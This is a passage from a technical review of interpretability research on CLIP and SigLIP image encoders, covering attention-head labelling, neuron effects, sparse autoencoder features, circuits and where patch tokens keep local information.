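For head A in the toy example, the scores on "red" are 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.09. The scores on "triangle" have a variance of 0.01. TextSpan first chooses "red", which accounts for 90% of the head's variance. Suppose the list also contains "crimson", pointing along (0.96, 0.28). The scores on "crimson" have a variance of 0.084, nearly as high as those on "red". But after TextSpan removes the red direction, the variance along "crimson" is less than 0.001, so it chooses "triangle" second.

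Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14, with 3,498 phrases that ChatGPT had written. For some heads, the top phrases share an obvious theme (layers and heads count from 0):

| Head | Theme | Two of the top five phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" |
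| Layer 22, head 2 | Kind of place | "Urban subway station", "Cozy home interior" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographical location | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Number | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

Other heads have no such theme. The top phrases for head 7 of layer 21 are a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, a picture from Rwanda and a pen. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the list of phrases may lack the right one, or that several heads may have a role only when they work together.

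Gandelsman and colleagues tested the labels causally on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to classify the bird by its background, and CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified only 47.7% of land birds on water. When they mean-ablated the heads whose phrases concerned geography or scenery, accuracy on land birds over water rose to 72.9%, while accuracy on land birds over land stayed at about 95%. Removing these heads thus reduced the influence of the background without harming bird recognition, as expected if the labels were correct.

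Part of that gain didn't depend on the labels. In a control that ablated ten random heads, the best of five tries raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group to 57.7%. Ablating the labelled heads had a smaller advantage over random ablation in the other two models. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 57.5% in ViT-B/16, where random ablation reached 52.3%, and from 37.2% to 43.3% in ViT-H/14, where random ablation had no benefit.

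### What neurons add through later heads

If the MLPs contribute so little directly, the neurons inside them must affect the output by some other route. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured one such route. A neuron writes to the tokens, attention heads in later layers pick up what it wrote, and those heads write to the class token. For one neuron, this second-order effect is

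φ = Σₕ Σᵢ (pᵢ αᵢₕ) (P Wₕ w)

where h runs over all heads in later layers, pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, and w is the vector that the neuron writes when active. The first bracket changes from picture to picture. The second is a fixed direction for each head.

In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the neurons with the largest second-order effects are in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the layers whose heads contribute most to the output. Gandelsman and colleagues compared two ways of ablating all the neurons in layer 9. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% when they replaced the activations with averages and let the rest of the network run, but 29.6% when they replaced only the second-order effects in the final sum. They attribute the difference to self-repair, because later layers can compensate for missing activations but not for terms removed from the final sum. The larger drop in accuracy therefore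 reflects how much the output normally depends on these terms, which is more than it would lose if the neurons stopped working.

Each neuron has a sizeable second-order effect on fewer than 2% of pictures. This effect lies roughly along one direction, although each later attention head could have sent it in a different direction. That direction accounts for 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects, compared with 11.0% for the overall effect of changing the activations. Replacing every neuron's effect with its best direction, scaled for each picture, barely lowered ImageNet accuracy. The remaining variance evidently matters little for naming the main object, though it might matter for other tasks.

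Gandelsman and colleagues labelled each direction by approximating it as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings, drawn from the 30,000 most common English words or from about 28,000 descriptions by ChatGPT. The top words for neuron 4 of layer 9 were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". Those for neuron 2914 were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures it affects most include both cars and boats. Many neurons are polysemantic in this way. Four words only partly describe a neuron, since it took 128 phrases per neuron to bring accuracy close to the original.

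If one neuron responds to two concepts, a picture containing one of them should push CLIP towards the other. Gandelsman and colleagues used this prediction to test their neuron labels. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they took the 100 neurons that best separate the two and collected words from their labels that had nothing obvious to do with deer. A language model wrote descriptions of dogs that included these words, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 out of 100 of these dog pictures as deer. The figure was 0.3 with words from random neurons, and 3.3 with words whose text embeddings resemble the difference between the classes. The other four pairs gave lower rates, from 5.3 to 8.0 in 100. For birds and frogs, the advantage over words chosen by embedding similarity (8.0 against 5.0) was smaller than the spread between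 repetitions. The labels can therefore predict mistakes, but CLIP does not misclassify most of these pictures.

### Neuron-head pairs in the ResNet version

These sums don't work for CLIP's ResNets. There, each addition is followed by a function that sets negative values to zero, so contributions from earlier layers no longer simply add up. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore decomposed only the last step, the attention pooling. They split the embedding into one term for each pair of a last-layer neuron n and a pooling head h:

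embedding = Σₙ Σₕ (Σᵢ αᵢₕ zᵢₙ) vₙₕ

Here zᵢₙ is the neuron's value at position i and vₙₕ is a fixed vector that comes from the weights.

In the RN50x16 model, Bu and Gandelsman replaced each neuron-head pair's contribution with its best single direction, and accuracy stayed at 70.7%. The formula guarantees this, since each pair's contribution is a number times the same vector. The results for whole neurons, which contribute through all 48 pooling heads, are more informative. Using one direction per neuron gave 66.9% accuracy and using four gave 70.0%, so a neuron's effect is mostly but not entirely one-dimensional. Contributions also vary greatly between pairs. Keeping the same 20% of pairs for every picture and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5 points.

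A pair is sometimes more specific than its neuron. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and with head 21 it responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. Other pairs are still polysemantic. Bu and Gandelsman used ablations to measure how important pairs are in general, but didn't test whether removing a "butterfly" pair harms the recognition of butterflies in particular. They also used the pairs to outline objects in photographs, choosing pairs whose directions match the name of a class. On PASCAL Context, a dataset of labelled scenes, the average overlap with the correct regions was 26.2%, against 22.8% for the earlier method MaskCLIP, but this took 20,000 pairs per class. With only the 100 best-matching pairs, the overlap was 20.0%, though one would expect the best matches to work best if the labels were precise.

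### Reading concepts from the weights

All the methods so far need pictures, and the choice of pictures affects what they find. If a head responds to coral reefs and the dataset has none, its contributions won't show it. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, removed this dependence with a method called SITH, which works on the matrix W of each attention head. Singular value decomposition rewrites what the head does to a token z as

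W z = Σⱼ σⱼ (uⱼ·z) vⱼ

The head measures how far the token points along a reading direction uⱼ, multiplies the result by a strength σⱼ, and writes that amount along a second direction vⱼ. In ViT-L/14, each head has 64 of these direction pairs, so the last four layers have 4,096 in total.

SITH then moves each writing direction into the shared space, corrects for the modality gap, and describes it as a sum of concepts from ConceptNet, a large public network of words and phrases. It adds concepts one at a time, choosing each for how well it matches the part of the direction that the earlier ones leave unexplained, with a bonus for resembling those already chosen. For example, it describes the strongest direction of head 8 in layer 23 as "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar phrases.

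Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate how coherent these sets of concepts are, and the sets scored higher than those produced by the same procedure without the bonus for resemblance. That is hardly surprising, and it is weak evidence about the directions themselves. It is stronger evidence that accuracy on four datasets fell only negligibly when the last layer's directions were replaced with their reconstructions from concepts. SITH identifies only what a head can write, not how often it does so, which depends on the pictures and on where the head attends.

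As a causal test, Gentile and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment. They used a language model to pick out directions whose concepts concerned backgrounds, then set the strengths of those directions to zero. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. They report 68.0% for setting whole heads, chosen by their TextSpan labels, to zero. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead, as in the original experiment, gave 72.9%. So removing SITH's finer-grained directions works better than removing whole heads only when no images are available to compute averages from.

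Other edits had small effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5% on a flower dataset and from 36.6% to 36.9% on an aircraft dataset. Suppressing directions for nudity and violence hardly changed how often the model retrieved the safe version of a caption or picture when given an unsafe query. For unsafe text queries, the rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5%, while a version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

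### Are the labels just the best match in a word list?

TextSpan always returns phrases, whatever the head does, and it can only return phrases from its list. The list also depended on earlier results, because after a first round Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more phrases of the kinds that had turned up, such as colours and letters. A head labelled "colour" might really respond to something the list doesn't name.

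Their main measure of quality doesn't show whether the phrases fit the heads. When they replaced every head's output with its projection onto 60 phrases, and averaged everything else, ViT-L/14's accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%. But a head in this model computes a value vector of 64 numbers, so its output can vary in only about 64 directions, and almost any 60 different phrases would cover most of them. The comparison with other lists is more useful. ChatGPT's phrases preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every size they tried, from 10 to 60 per head, so the phrases fit the heads better than arbitrary directions.

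SITH provides another check by examining the same model with a different procedure and vocabulary. TextSpan's top phrases for head 7 of layer 22 are mostly about seasons, and SITH describes the head's strongest direction with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For head 4 of layer 20, TextSpan found phrases about the number of people in a picture, and SITH gives "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two combatants". For the location head in layer 21, one of SITH's directions concerns the coast of southern California. Gentile and colleagues chose these examples for display, so the examples don't show how often the two methods agree. Both methods also rely on CLIP's text encoder and would share its errors. Still, agreement this close would be unlikely if the themes came from the word lists.

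The objection is stronger against the exact wording. For the pair that responds to butterfly clothing, Bu and Gandelsman got the words "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", but nothing about clothes. A longer list wouldn't have helped, because the pair's direction is much closer to the embedding of "butterfly" than to that of "butterfly clothing". They found the more specific meaning only by looking at the pictures. A text label can be right about the general topic and still miss what distinguishes a component from its neighbours.

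The Waterbirds experiment supports only the labels for locations and backgrounds. A similar test of the "colour" label would remove the colour heads and check whether the model gets worse at colours but not at shapes. The 2023 paper illustrates the colour and counting heads by retrieving similar pictures, such as other pictures with two objects, but doesn't report this kind of ablation for them.

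### What carries over to SigLIP

The experiments above all used CLIP models, so for SigLIP one can reason only from the architecture. SigLIP's attention pooling takes a weighted sum over the final patch tokens:

pooled vector = Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢₕ Wₕ LN(zᵢ)

One can still split this sum exactly by pooling head and by patch, and run TextSpan on the pooling heads. But a head in an earlier layer can reach the output only through the pooling heads. SigLIP therefore lacks the direct route from a late head to the embedding, which carries most of the information in CLIP. The nearest equivalent is the two-step route that Gandelsman and colleagues traced for neurons.

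Neuron-head pairs need the least adaptation for SigLIP because Bu and Gandelsman designed them for attention pooling. A neuron in SigLIP's last MLP adds a fixed vector to a patch token, and each pooling head maps that vector to a fixed direction, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. Singular value decomposition also works on any head's weights, but the results are harder to label. Each pooling head applies its own matrix to a direction written by an ordinary head, so that direction has no single counterpart in the space shared with text.

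Google's released SigLIP code also has an MLP after the pooling attention. The embedding is the pooled vector plus this MLP's output, and that output doesn't split into separate terms for heads or patches. One could replace the output with its average and measure the loss of accuracy, as the 2023 paper did for CLIP's MLPs. This would show how much of SigLIP's embedding the decomposition can explain.

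## What features do sparse autoencoders find in CLIP and SigLIP?

A single neuron in CLIP can respond to both cars and boats, so no single label fits it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to separate such mixtures into features that each represent one thing. The features an SAE finds depend on the layer, the tokens, the training images, the dictionary size and the number of features that can be active at once.

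*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach and colleagues, 2025) trains SAEs on CLIP's ViT-L/14 and on a SigLIP model with about 400 million parameters. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of the smaller ViT-B/32. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) studies only CLIP's final embedding. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares CLIP with DINOv2 and with a transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

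| Study | Encoders | Vectors the SAE rewrites | Training data | Dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14, SigLIP | For CLIP, class token after four layers, and final embedding | ImageNet | Up to 65,536 |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Residual stream, every layer | Mainly ImageNet | 49,152 |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 | Final embedding | CC3M, captioned web pictures | 4,096 to 24,576 |
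| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/16, DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | All tokens, every layer | ImageNet | Varies by layer |

Another variant, PatchSAE by Lim and colleagues, shows where in a picture a feature is active, as Joseph and colleagues describe it.

### Scoring a feature by its pictures

Pach and colleagues wanted to measure how narrowly a feature responds without having to name it. Their monosemanticity score uses a second image encoder as a judge. Let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity of the judge's embeddings for pictures n and m. Let aₙ be the feature's activation on picture n, rescaled so that its weakest activation is 0 and its strongest is 1. Then

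MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different pictures. The equation in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but the reported scores go up to 1.00, which only the weighted average can produce.

Suppose there are four pictures: two of parrots, one of a ruler and one of a phone. The judge gives the two parrots a similarity of 0.70 and every other pair 0.05. A feature with activations of 1.0 and 0.8 on the parrots and 0 on the rest scores 0.70, because only the parrot pair has any weight. Another feature has activations of 1.0 on the first parrot and the ruler, 0.5 on the second parrot and 0 on the phone. It scores (0.05 + 0.35 + 0.025) / 2, or about 0.21.

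When scored using DINOv2, the raw units of CLIP's ViT-L/14 all got about 0.01. An SAE with no more features than the final embedding has dimensions raised the average to 0.16 and the best score to 0.82. With four times as many features, the average was 0.23. A feature that responds to close-ups of koalas scored 0.9, so the typical feature is much less focused than the examples papers tend to show.

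The raw units are a weak baseline for two reasons. They are coordinates of the residual stream or the embedding, not the MLP neurons that researchers have labelled in CLIP. They also have some value for every picture, so after rescaling, most pictures get a middling weight and the score ends up near the average similarity of two random ImageNet pictures. A unit can therefore score low because it is dense, even if its strongest pictures all show the same thing.

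In Pach and colleagues' tests, sparser SAEs had higher average scores but explained less of the variance in CLIP's embeddings. With only one active feature per picture, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31% of the variance. The average score fell to 0.16 with 20 active features and 0.07 with 50, while the variance explained rose to 67% and 75%. With 64 times as many features as dimensions, the best score reached 1.00 but the average fell to 0.13. A perfect score may just mean that a feature responds to a handful of nearly identical pictures.

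The team checked the score against human judgement by showing 71 paid online workers 1,000 pairs of units. Each unit was represented by the 16 pictures that activate it most, and the workers chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Their majority vote agreed with the score for 79% of pairs. Agreement was about 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. But the workers saw only the pictures that activate each unit most, and some CLIP neurons respond to different things at medium strength.

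For SigLIP, Pach and colleagues used a small CLIP model to measure image similarity. Any two pictures get a fairly high similarity score from this model, so raw units scored 0.48 in both CLIP and SigLIP. SAE features from the last layer averaged 0.62 in both. By this measure, last-layer features are equally focused in SigLIP, which is trained with a sigmoid loss, and CLIP, which is trained with a softmax loss, although the models also differ in size and training data. In earlier layers, SigLIP's features scored lower, averaging 0.53 at layer 21 compared with 0.63 at layer 22 of CLIP. That comparison is less clear because SigLIP has no class token.

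Most of these figures come from a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct each vector from a small first part of its dictionary, then from a larger part that contains the first, and so on. The earliest features therefore have to capture broad content. Pach and colleagues tested whether this produces a hierarchy that people would recognise, using species-labelled photographs from iNaturalist. They gave the dictionary nested levels of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they measured how far down the tree of life the photographs that activate it most still belong to the same group. The average depth was 3.3 for the first three features and 4.1 for those in the last level, so the later features were more specific, but by less than one level of the tree.

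### How many features have a name?

A feature can have a high monosemanticity score, meaning that its pictures resemble one another, without any word describing them. To test whether words matched the features of CLIP's final embedding, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared those features with CLIP's text embeddings of common single words from web captions. They required a cosine similarity above 0.42 between feature and word, a best word at least twice as similar as the second best, and a one-to-one match between words and features.

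In the main SAE for ViT-L/14, 140 of 6,144 features (about 2%) met all three conditions. These included "smile", "trio", "ireland" and "germany". The "smile" feature responded most strongly to pictures of smiling people and to captions that mention smiles.

The true share of features with a clear meaning is probably higher. The word list contains near-synonyms such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a good colour feature can fail the second condition because two words fit it equally well. That condition alone was met by 1,429 features, and the similarity threshold alone by 1,136. The number that meet the threshold also depends on whether the SAE's learned offset is subtracted from the text embeddings before they are compared. An earlier method subtracted it, and the highest similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.2. Zaigrajew and colleagues left the step out, which raised the similarities of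 well-matched features to about 0.5 but hardly affected which feature best matched a word.

The type of SAE matters even more. With the same CLIP embeddings, dictionary size and three conditions, the SAEs yielded between 8 and 238 named features. An SAE with a weak penalty on activity yielded the fewest, and one limited to 64 active features yielded the most. The number of interpretable features therefore depends as much on the SAE as on CLIP.

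In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that language-model SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn different features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* cites their paper among the known limitations of SAEs. Features can differ between runs because the training objective rewards any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well from few directions, and many dictionaries may do so about equally well. A "smile" feature from one run shows that the embedding contains information about smiles, but CLIP does not necessarily use that exact direction as a unit.

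SAEs also lose information unless they use many features. Zaigrajew and colleagues' main SAE is a kind of Matryoshka SAE, trained with several limits at once on how many features can be active. It leaves only 0.7% of the variance unexplained on ImageNet, but about 17% of its features (around 1,050) are active for a typical image, which is more than the 768 numbers in the original embedding. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that the weakest activations help with reconstruction and carry little meaning.

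The SAE trained with 64 active features left 17% of the variance unexplained. An ImageNet classifier gave the same answer for its reconstructions as for the original embeddings in 93.0% of cases, compared with 98.7% for the main SAE. The unexplained variance matters for interpretation because studying the features alone can't show what it contains.

Inside ViT-B/32, Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active SAE features per patch token, compared with 20 to 50 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2. Images may need more features than text, but these counts also depend on how strongly each SAE's training penalises active features.

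### Which features change the output?

A feature can have a high score and a fitting name without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Pach and colleagues used LLaVA, an open system that passes patch tokens from CLIP to a language model. They placed an SAE between CLIP and the language model and set chosen features to fixed values in every token. When LLaVA was given a blank white picture and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" feature changed the poem's subject to pencils. Lowering a "knife" feature made LLaVA leave out the knives when it described a cutting board.

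In a broader test, they raised 1,000 features one at a time, again with the white picture, and asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. They then used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 pictures that most activate the feature. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. By comparison, a picture had an average similarity of 0.185 to a random class name and 0.283 to its correct one, so the gain from steering was about half the difference between those two scores. On average, the features affect the output in the direction that their pictures suggest, though the average doesn't show how many of them do. The interventions were also artificial, because the team suppressed features by giving them negative activations, which the SAE itself never produces.

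Joseph and colleagues counted the features that have a focused effect on CLIP's word probabilities. They fixed one feature at a time at a high value across all patches and measured how CLIP's probabilities for about 5,000 words changed. Their steerability measure is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over pictures. A feature scores about 1 if it moves all the probability to one word and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten words.

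Of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". The other features spread their effect over many words or had almost no effect. Joseph and colleagues suggest that CLIP may not use these features, that they may work only together with others, or that the vocabulary may lack the right word.

SAE features and the model's own neurons are steerable at similar rates, so SAEs provide more steerable units mainly because they have many more units in total. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features could bring up about 550 of the words and the neurons about 50.

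Steerability measures only how concentrated the effect is. A feature that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" would score well, and it doesn't measure whether the "dragon" feature responds to pictures of dragons. Experiments on specific tasks come closer to a causal test of a label. Joseph and colleagues suppressed features for blond hair to improve gender classification on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead strengthened features and observed the effect on a gender classifier that they had trained on CLIP embeddings of the same portraits. Strengthening a "bearded" or "glasses" feature pushed the classifier towards "male", and strengthening "blonde" pushed it towards "female". The features affected the classifier as their names suggest, but these experiments covered only a few hand-picked features.

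### Labelling 6,600 features by hand

Most SAE studies of vision models look at late layers and present selected examples. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead trains TopK SAEs on every layer of three models (a transformer supervised with ImageNet labels, CLIP and DINOv2) and labels features from each layer by hand. For each layer, it uses a dictionary size and a number of active features that leave less than 15% of the activations unexplained. Deeper layers generally need a larger dictionary or more active features, except for the last two.

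Researchers usually display a feature by showing the whole images that activate it most. This worked badly in early layers, where many features are active on a single patch and the full image doesn't show which one. When the team also displayed the patches themselves, features that had looked meaningless turned out to respond consistently to small patterns. One feature in the first layer of the supervised model detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls within a single patch.

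The team then compared features with raw neurons in a blind test. For each layer, they drew 640 displays at random from both kinds of unit and rated each as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same task, to check that the researchers' familiarity with SAEs hadn't biased the result. Both groups rated features as clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where some features represented things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

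The main survey labelled 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in all, and sorted them into eleven categories, including line, colour, texture, object, position, "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable". Features in early layers mostly represented colours, lines and other simple patterns, while later layers had more features for objects and parts of objects. For example, a feature in the sixth layer of the supervised model responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

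CLIP and DINOv2 showed a similar progression, so the training method made little visible difference at this level of detail, even though only CLIP had learned from captions. But the categories are broad, and two models with the same number of "object" features can still have features for quite different objects.

The team found no concise description for some features, even when their top patches clearly shared a pattern, so these features would fail a test based on text.

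Curve detectors and position detectors, two kinds of early feature, show how precise these patterns can be. The team measured how features in the supervised model responded to artificial pictures with a curve in each patch, drawn at different angles. Each curve detector responded at a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle. Position detectors respond to a place in the frame, whatever the picture shows. The team found them by measuring how much a feature's activity indicates about a patch's position. In early layers, these features responded to single rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers, they covered broader regions, probably because attention had mixed information across positions. Together, the position detectors covered every part of the frame.

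### From features to circuits

The residual replacement model in the paper's title is a simplified copy of the network, made of SAE features. Each feature is a node, with links from each layer to the next. An extra node in every layer holds what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The team averaged each feature's activation over all tokens to keep the result readable, so the model doesn't show which patch influenced which. The links also replace the attention and MLP steps without explaining them.

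The importance of a link from feature u to feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the score for the chosen class minus the average score over all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u. Suppose u has an activation of 3 and a median of 1. If raising u by one unit raises d by 0.5, and raising d by one unit raises m by 0.4, the link's importance is 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4. This estimates how much m would fall if u returned to its median, counting only the effect through d.

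The team built each circuit backwards, starting with the k features in the last layer that matter most for the class. They then selected the k features in the previous layer that were most strongly linked to those, and repeated this step down to the first layer. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so they also used a method that removes unreliable parts of the gradient calculation.

In the supervised model, a circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple begins with green-colour features in layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6 and become features for round fruit by layer 8. From layer 9 to the last layer, the main feature is one specific to Granny Smith apples. In another circuit, colour contrasts combine into a line detector, which feeds a simple curve detector, and both contribute to a more complex one. Researchers had earlier found the same sequence in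 Inception v1, which has a very different architecture but was also trained on labels.

To measure how well a circuit C accounts for a class score, the team computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every feature set to its median. They averaged this over many circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, and capped values at 1. They also measured causality, the average relative drop in later features of the circuit after removing earlier ones. The table gives percentages for 1,500 ImageNet pictures.

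| | Supervised | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Faithfulness, neuron circuits | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Faithfulness, feature circuits with uncorrected gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Faithfulness, feature circuits | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Causality, feature circuits | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |

In all three models, features make much better circuits than neurons. The improvement is largest for CLIP, whose neuron circuits do little better than random features. An analysis based on neurons would therefore underestimate how much of CLIP's behaviour a small circuit can capture.

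The fourth row, with the supervised model first and CLIP last, shows how well this method reproduces ImageNet scores from a limited set of features. It doesn't reliably rank the training methods, because the supervised model was trained to predict the ImageNet classes used in the test, while DINOv2 needs an added classifier to produce class scores. The models also saw different training pictures, and DINOv2 uses smaller patches. The gradient correction alone added 30 points for CLIP and about 20 for each of the others, far more than the 2.8 points between CLIP and DINOv2. The three models are practically equal on the causality measure. The ranking also doesn't establish which model has the more interpretable features, since a faithful circuit can consist of features that nobody can name.

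The study's strongest causal test concerns misleading cues. Photographs of freight cars in ImageNet often show graffiti, and the supervised model's "freight car" feature drew partly on a graffiti feature. The team looked for such cues in seven classes, using the circuit for one picture per class, and ablated the feature responsible. The model's average score for telling pictures of the real object from pictures containing only the cue then rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that examined all the training pictures in each class reached 0.917 on the same task. The labels on these features therefore predicted what removing them would do, although the test covered only the supervised model.

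### Do pictures and captions share features?

The evidence is mixed on whether SAEs trained on CLIP's shared embedding space find features that respond to both pictures and text, such as one for pictures of dogs and the word "dog". Such features might be expected because CLIP's loss compares pictures with captions. But when Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025, cited in *Sparse CLIP* by Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the shared space of existing CLIP models, most of the features they found were active only for pictures or only for text.

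The "smile" feature that Zaigrajew and colleagues found responds to both pictures and captions. They had first subtracted the average picture embedding from every picture embedding and the average text embedding from every caption embedding, which removes the constant part of the modality gap. This could matter a good deal. For example, a dog picture might have the embedding d + p and its caption d + q, where d stands for "dog", p is common to all pictures and q to all captions. An SAE can store d + p and d + q as separate features, each active for one modality, even though both contain d. After the subtraction, one feature can represent both. The gap may therefore account for some of the single-modality features, but probably not all of them, because pictures contain a lot that captions leave out.

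Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained an SAE on captions alone and applied it to pictures. One version left only 1.5% of the variance in picture embeddings unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the same kind of SAE trained on pictures. This is weaker evidence for a shared dictionary than it seems, because the SAE used about 1,200 active features per picture to describe vectors of 768 numbers. With that many directions, it could probably reconstruct most vectors of that length even if individual features meant different things in the two modalities.

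### Sparsity during training

All these SAEs try to decompose a model after it has been trained. Qin and colleagues instead changed CLIP's training so that the embedding itself is sparse. They added a ReLU after the final projection, which sets negative values to zero, and widened the projection from 768 to 55,296 dimensions for ViT-L/14.

Sparsity might emerge even though the loss has no term for it. The softmax loss pushes down the cosine between a picture and a mismatched caption. Because the ReLU prevents negative coordinates, the lowest possible cosine is zero, and two embeddings reach it only if they share no active coordinates. The model can therefore reduce its loss by using different coordinates for unrelated content. A matched pair can have a cosine above zero only if its picture and caption share active coordinates, which favours features that work for both modalities. The ReLU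 also makes the choice of coordinate axes matter more than in ordinary CLIP, because rotating the embeddings would generally make some values negative.

In small experiments with 15 million picture–caption pairs, the ReLU and the wider embedding were both necessary. The ReLU alone lowered accuracy, while the wider embedding alone brought no improvement and left every coordinate active. Forcing sparsity from the start, with a penalty or a TopK limit, gave much worse accuracy than the ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually. Lowering the cap on the scale t in the softmax loss made the embeddings sparser, though Qin and colleagues cannot fully explain why. A cap of 20 substantially reduced accuracy.

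They then trained two large models on 2.2 billion pairs. In the one with a cap of 50, only 0.66% of the coordinates are active on average. Without labelled examples, it scored 77.1% on ImageNet, while an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison scored 78.0%. Across six such benchmarks, it averaged 75.6% and the ordinary model 75.1%. For a released SAE on a smaller CLIP model, replacing the activations with their reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. Sparsity evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy much when the task is to name the main object.

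Qin and colleagues compared interpretability using a score called clarity. Like the monosemanticity score, it measures how similar a feature's activating pictures are, but it gives every picture the same weight. They measured similarity with OpenAI's CLIP. On ImageNet, random pictures scored 0.485, two released CLIP SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the sparser of the two new models, with a cap of 40, scored 0.559. This favours sparsity during training, but at least one of the SAEs came from the much smaller ViT-B/32, so some of the difference may come from the encoder.

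The sparse models did worse at matching pictures with full captions. On COCO, the ordinary model ranked the right caption first for 62.7% of pictures, the sparse model for 59.9% and the sparser one for 57.0%. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse embeddings mostly describe a picture's main subject, whereas COCO captions usually mention several things. If so, their features may be clearer partly because they leave out the rest of the picture, since features are easier to keep apart when each embedding describes only one object.

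## Where does the image encoder keep local and whole-image information?

A vision transformer has one token for each patch of the image, but CLIP's loss doesn't require each token to describe its own patch. The loss depends on the image only through its embedding, which comes from the class token. An attention head weights a patch token by its content, not its place in the sequence, so shuffling the patch tokens just before the last layer wouldn't change the embedding. CLIP discards the patch tokens that the last layer outputs, so the loss gives them no training signal.

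Local information mostly stays in place because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but training can obscure it with other information, and the loss does not directly penalize this.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) measured how much position information survives in the final patch tokens by training a linear classifier to predict each token's place in the grid. For ordinary tokens in the Base version of OpenCLIP, the classifier chose the correct place out of 196 in 6.8% of cases. Its average error was 3.9 patches, compared with 5.35 for always guessing the centre. For DINOv2's Small model, it chose the correct place out of 1,369 in 28.1% of cases, with an average error of 1.1 patches. They attribute DINOv2's better result to its masked-prediction loss, which acts directly on the patch tokens, though the two models also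 differ in their training images and patch size.

### High-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that some patch tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths) lose almost all their local content. In the largest DINOv2 model, most final patch tokens have a norm below 100, but 2.37% have a norm above 150 and are roughly ten times as long as the rest. These long tokens stand out from about layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They tend to appear where a patch closely resembles its four neighbours, as in a plain background.

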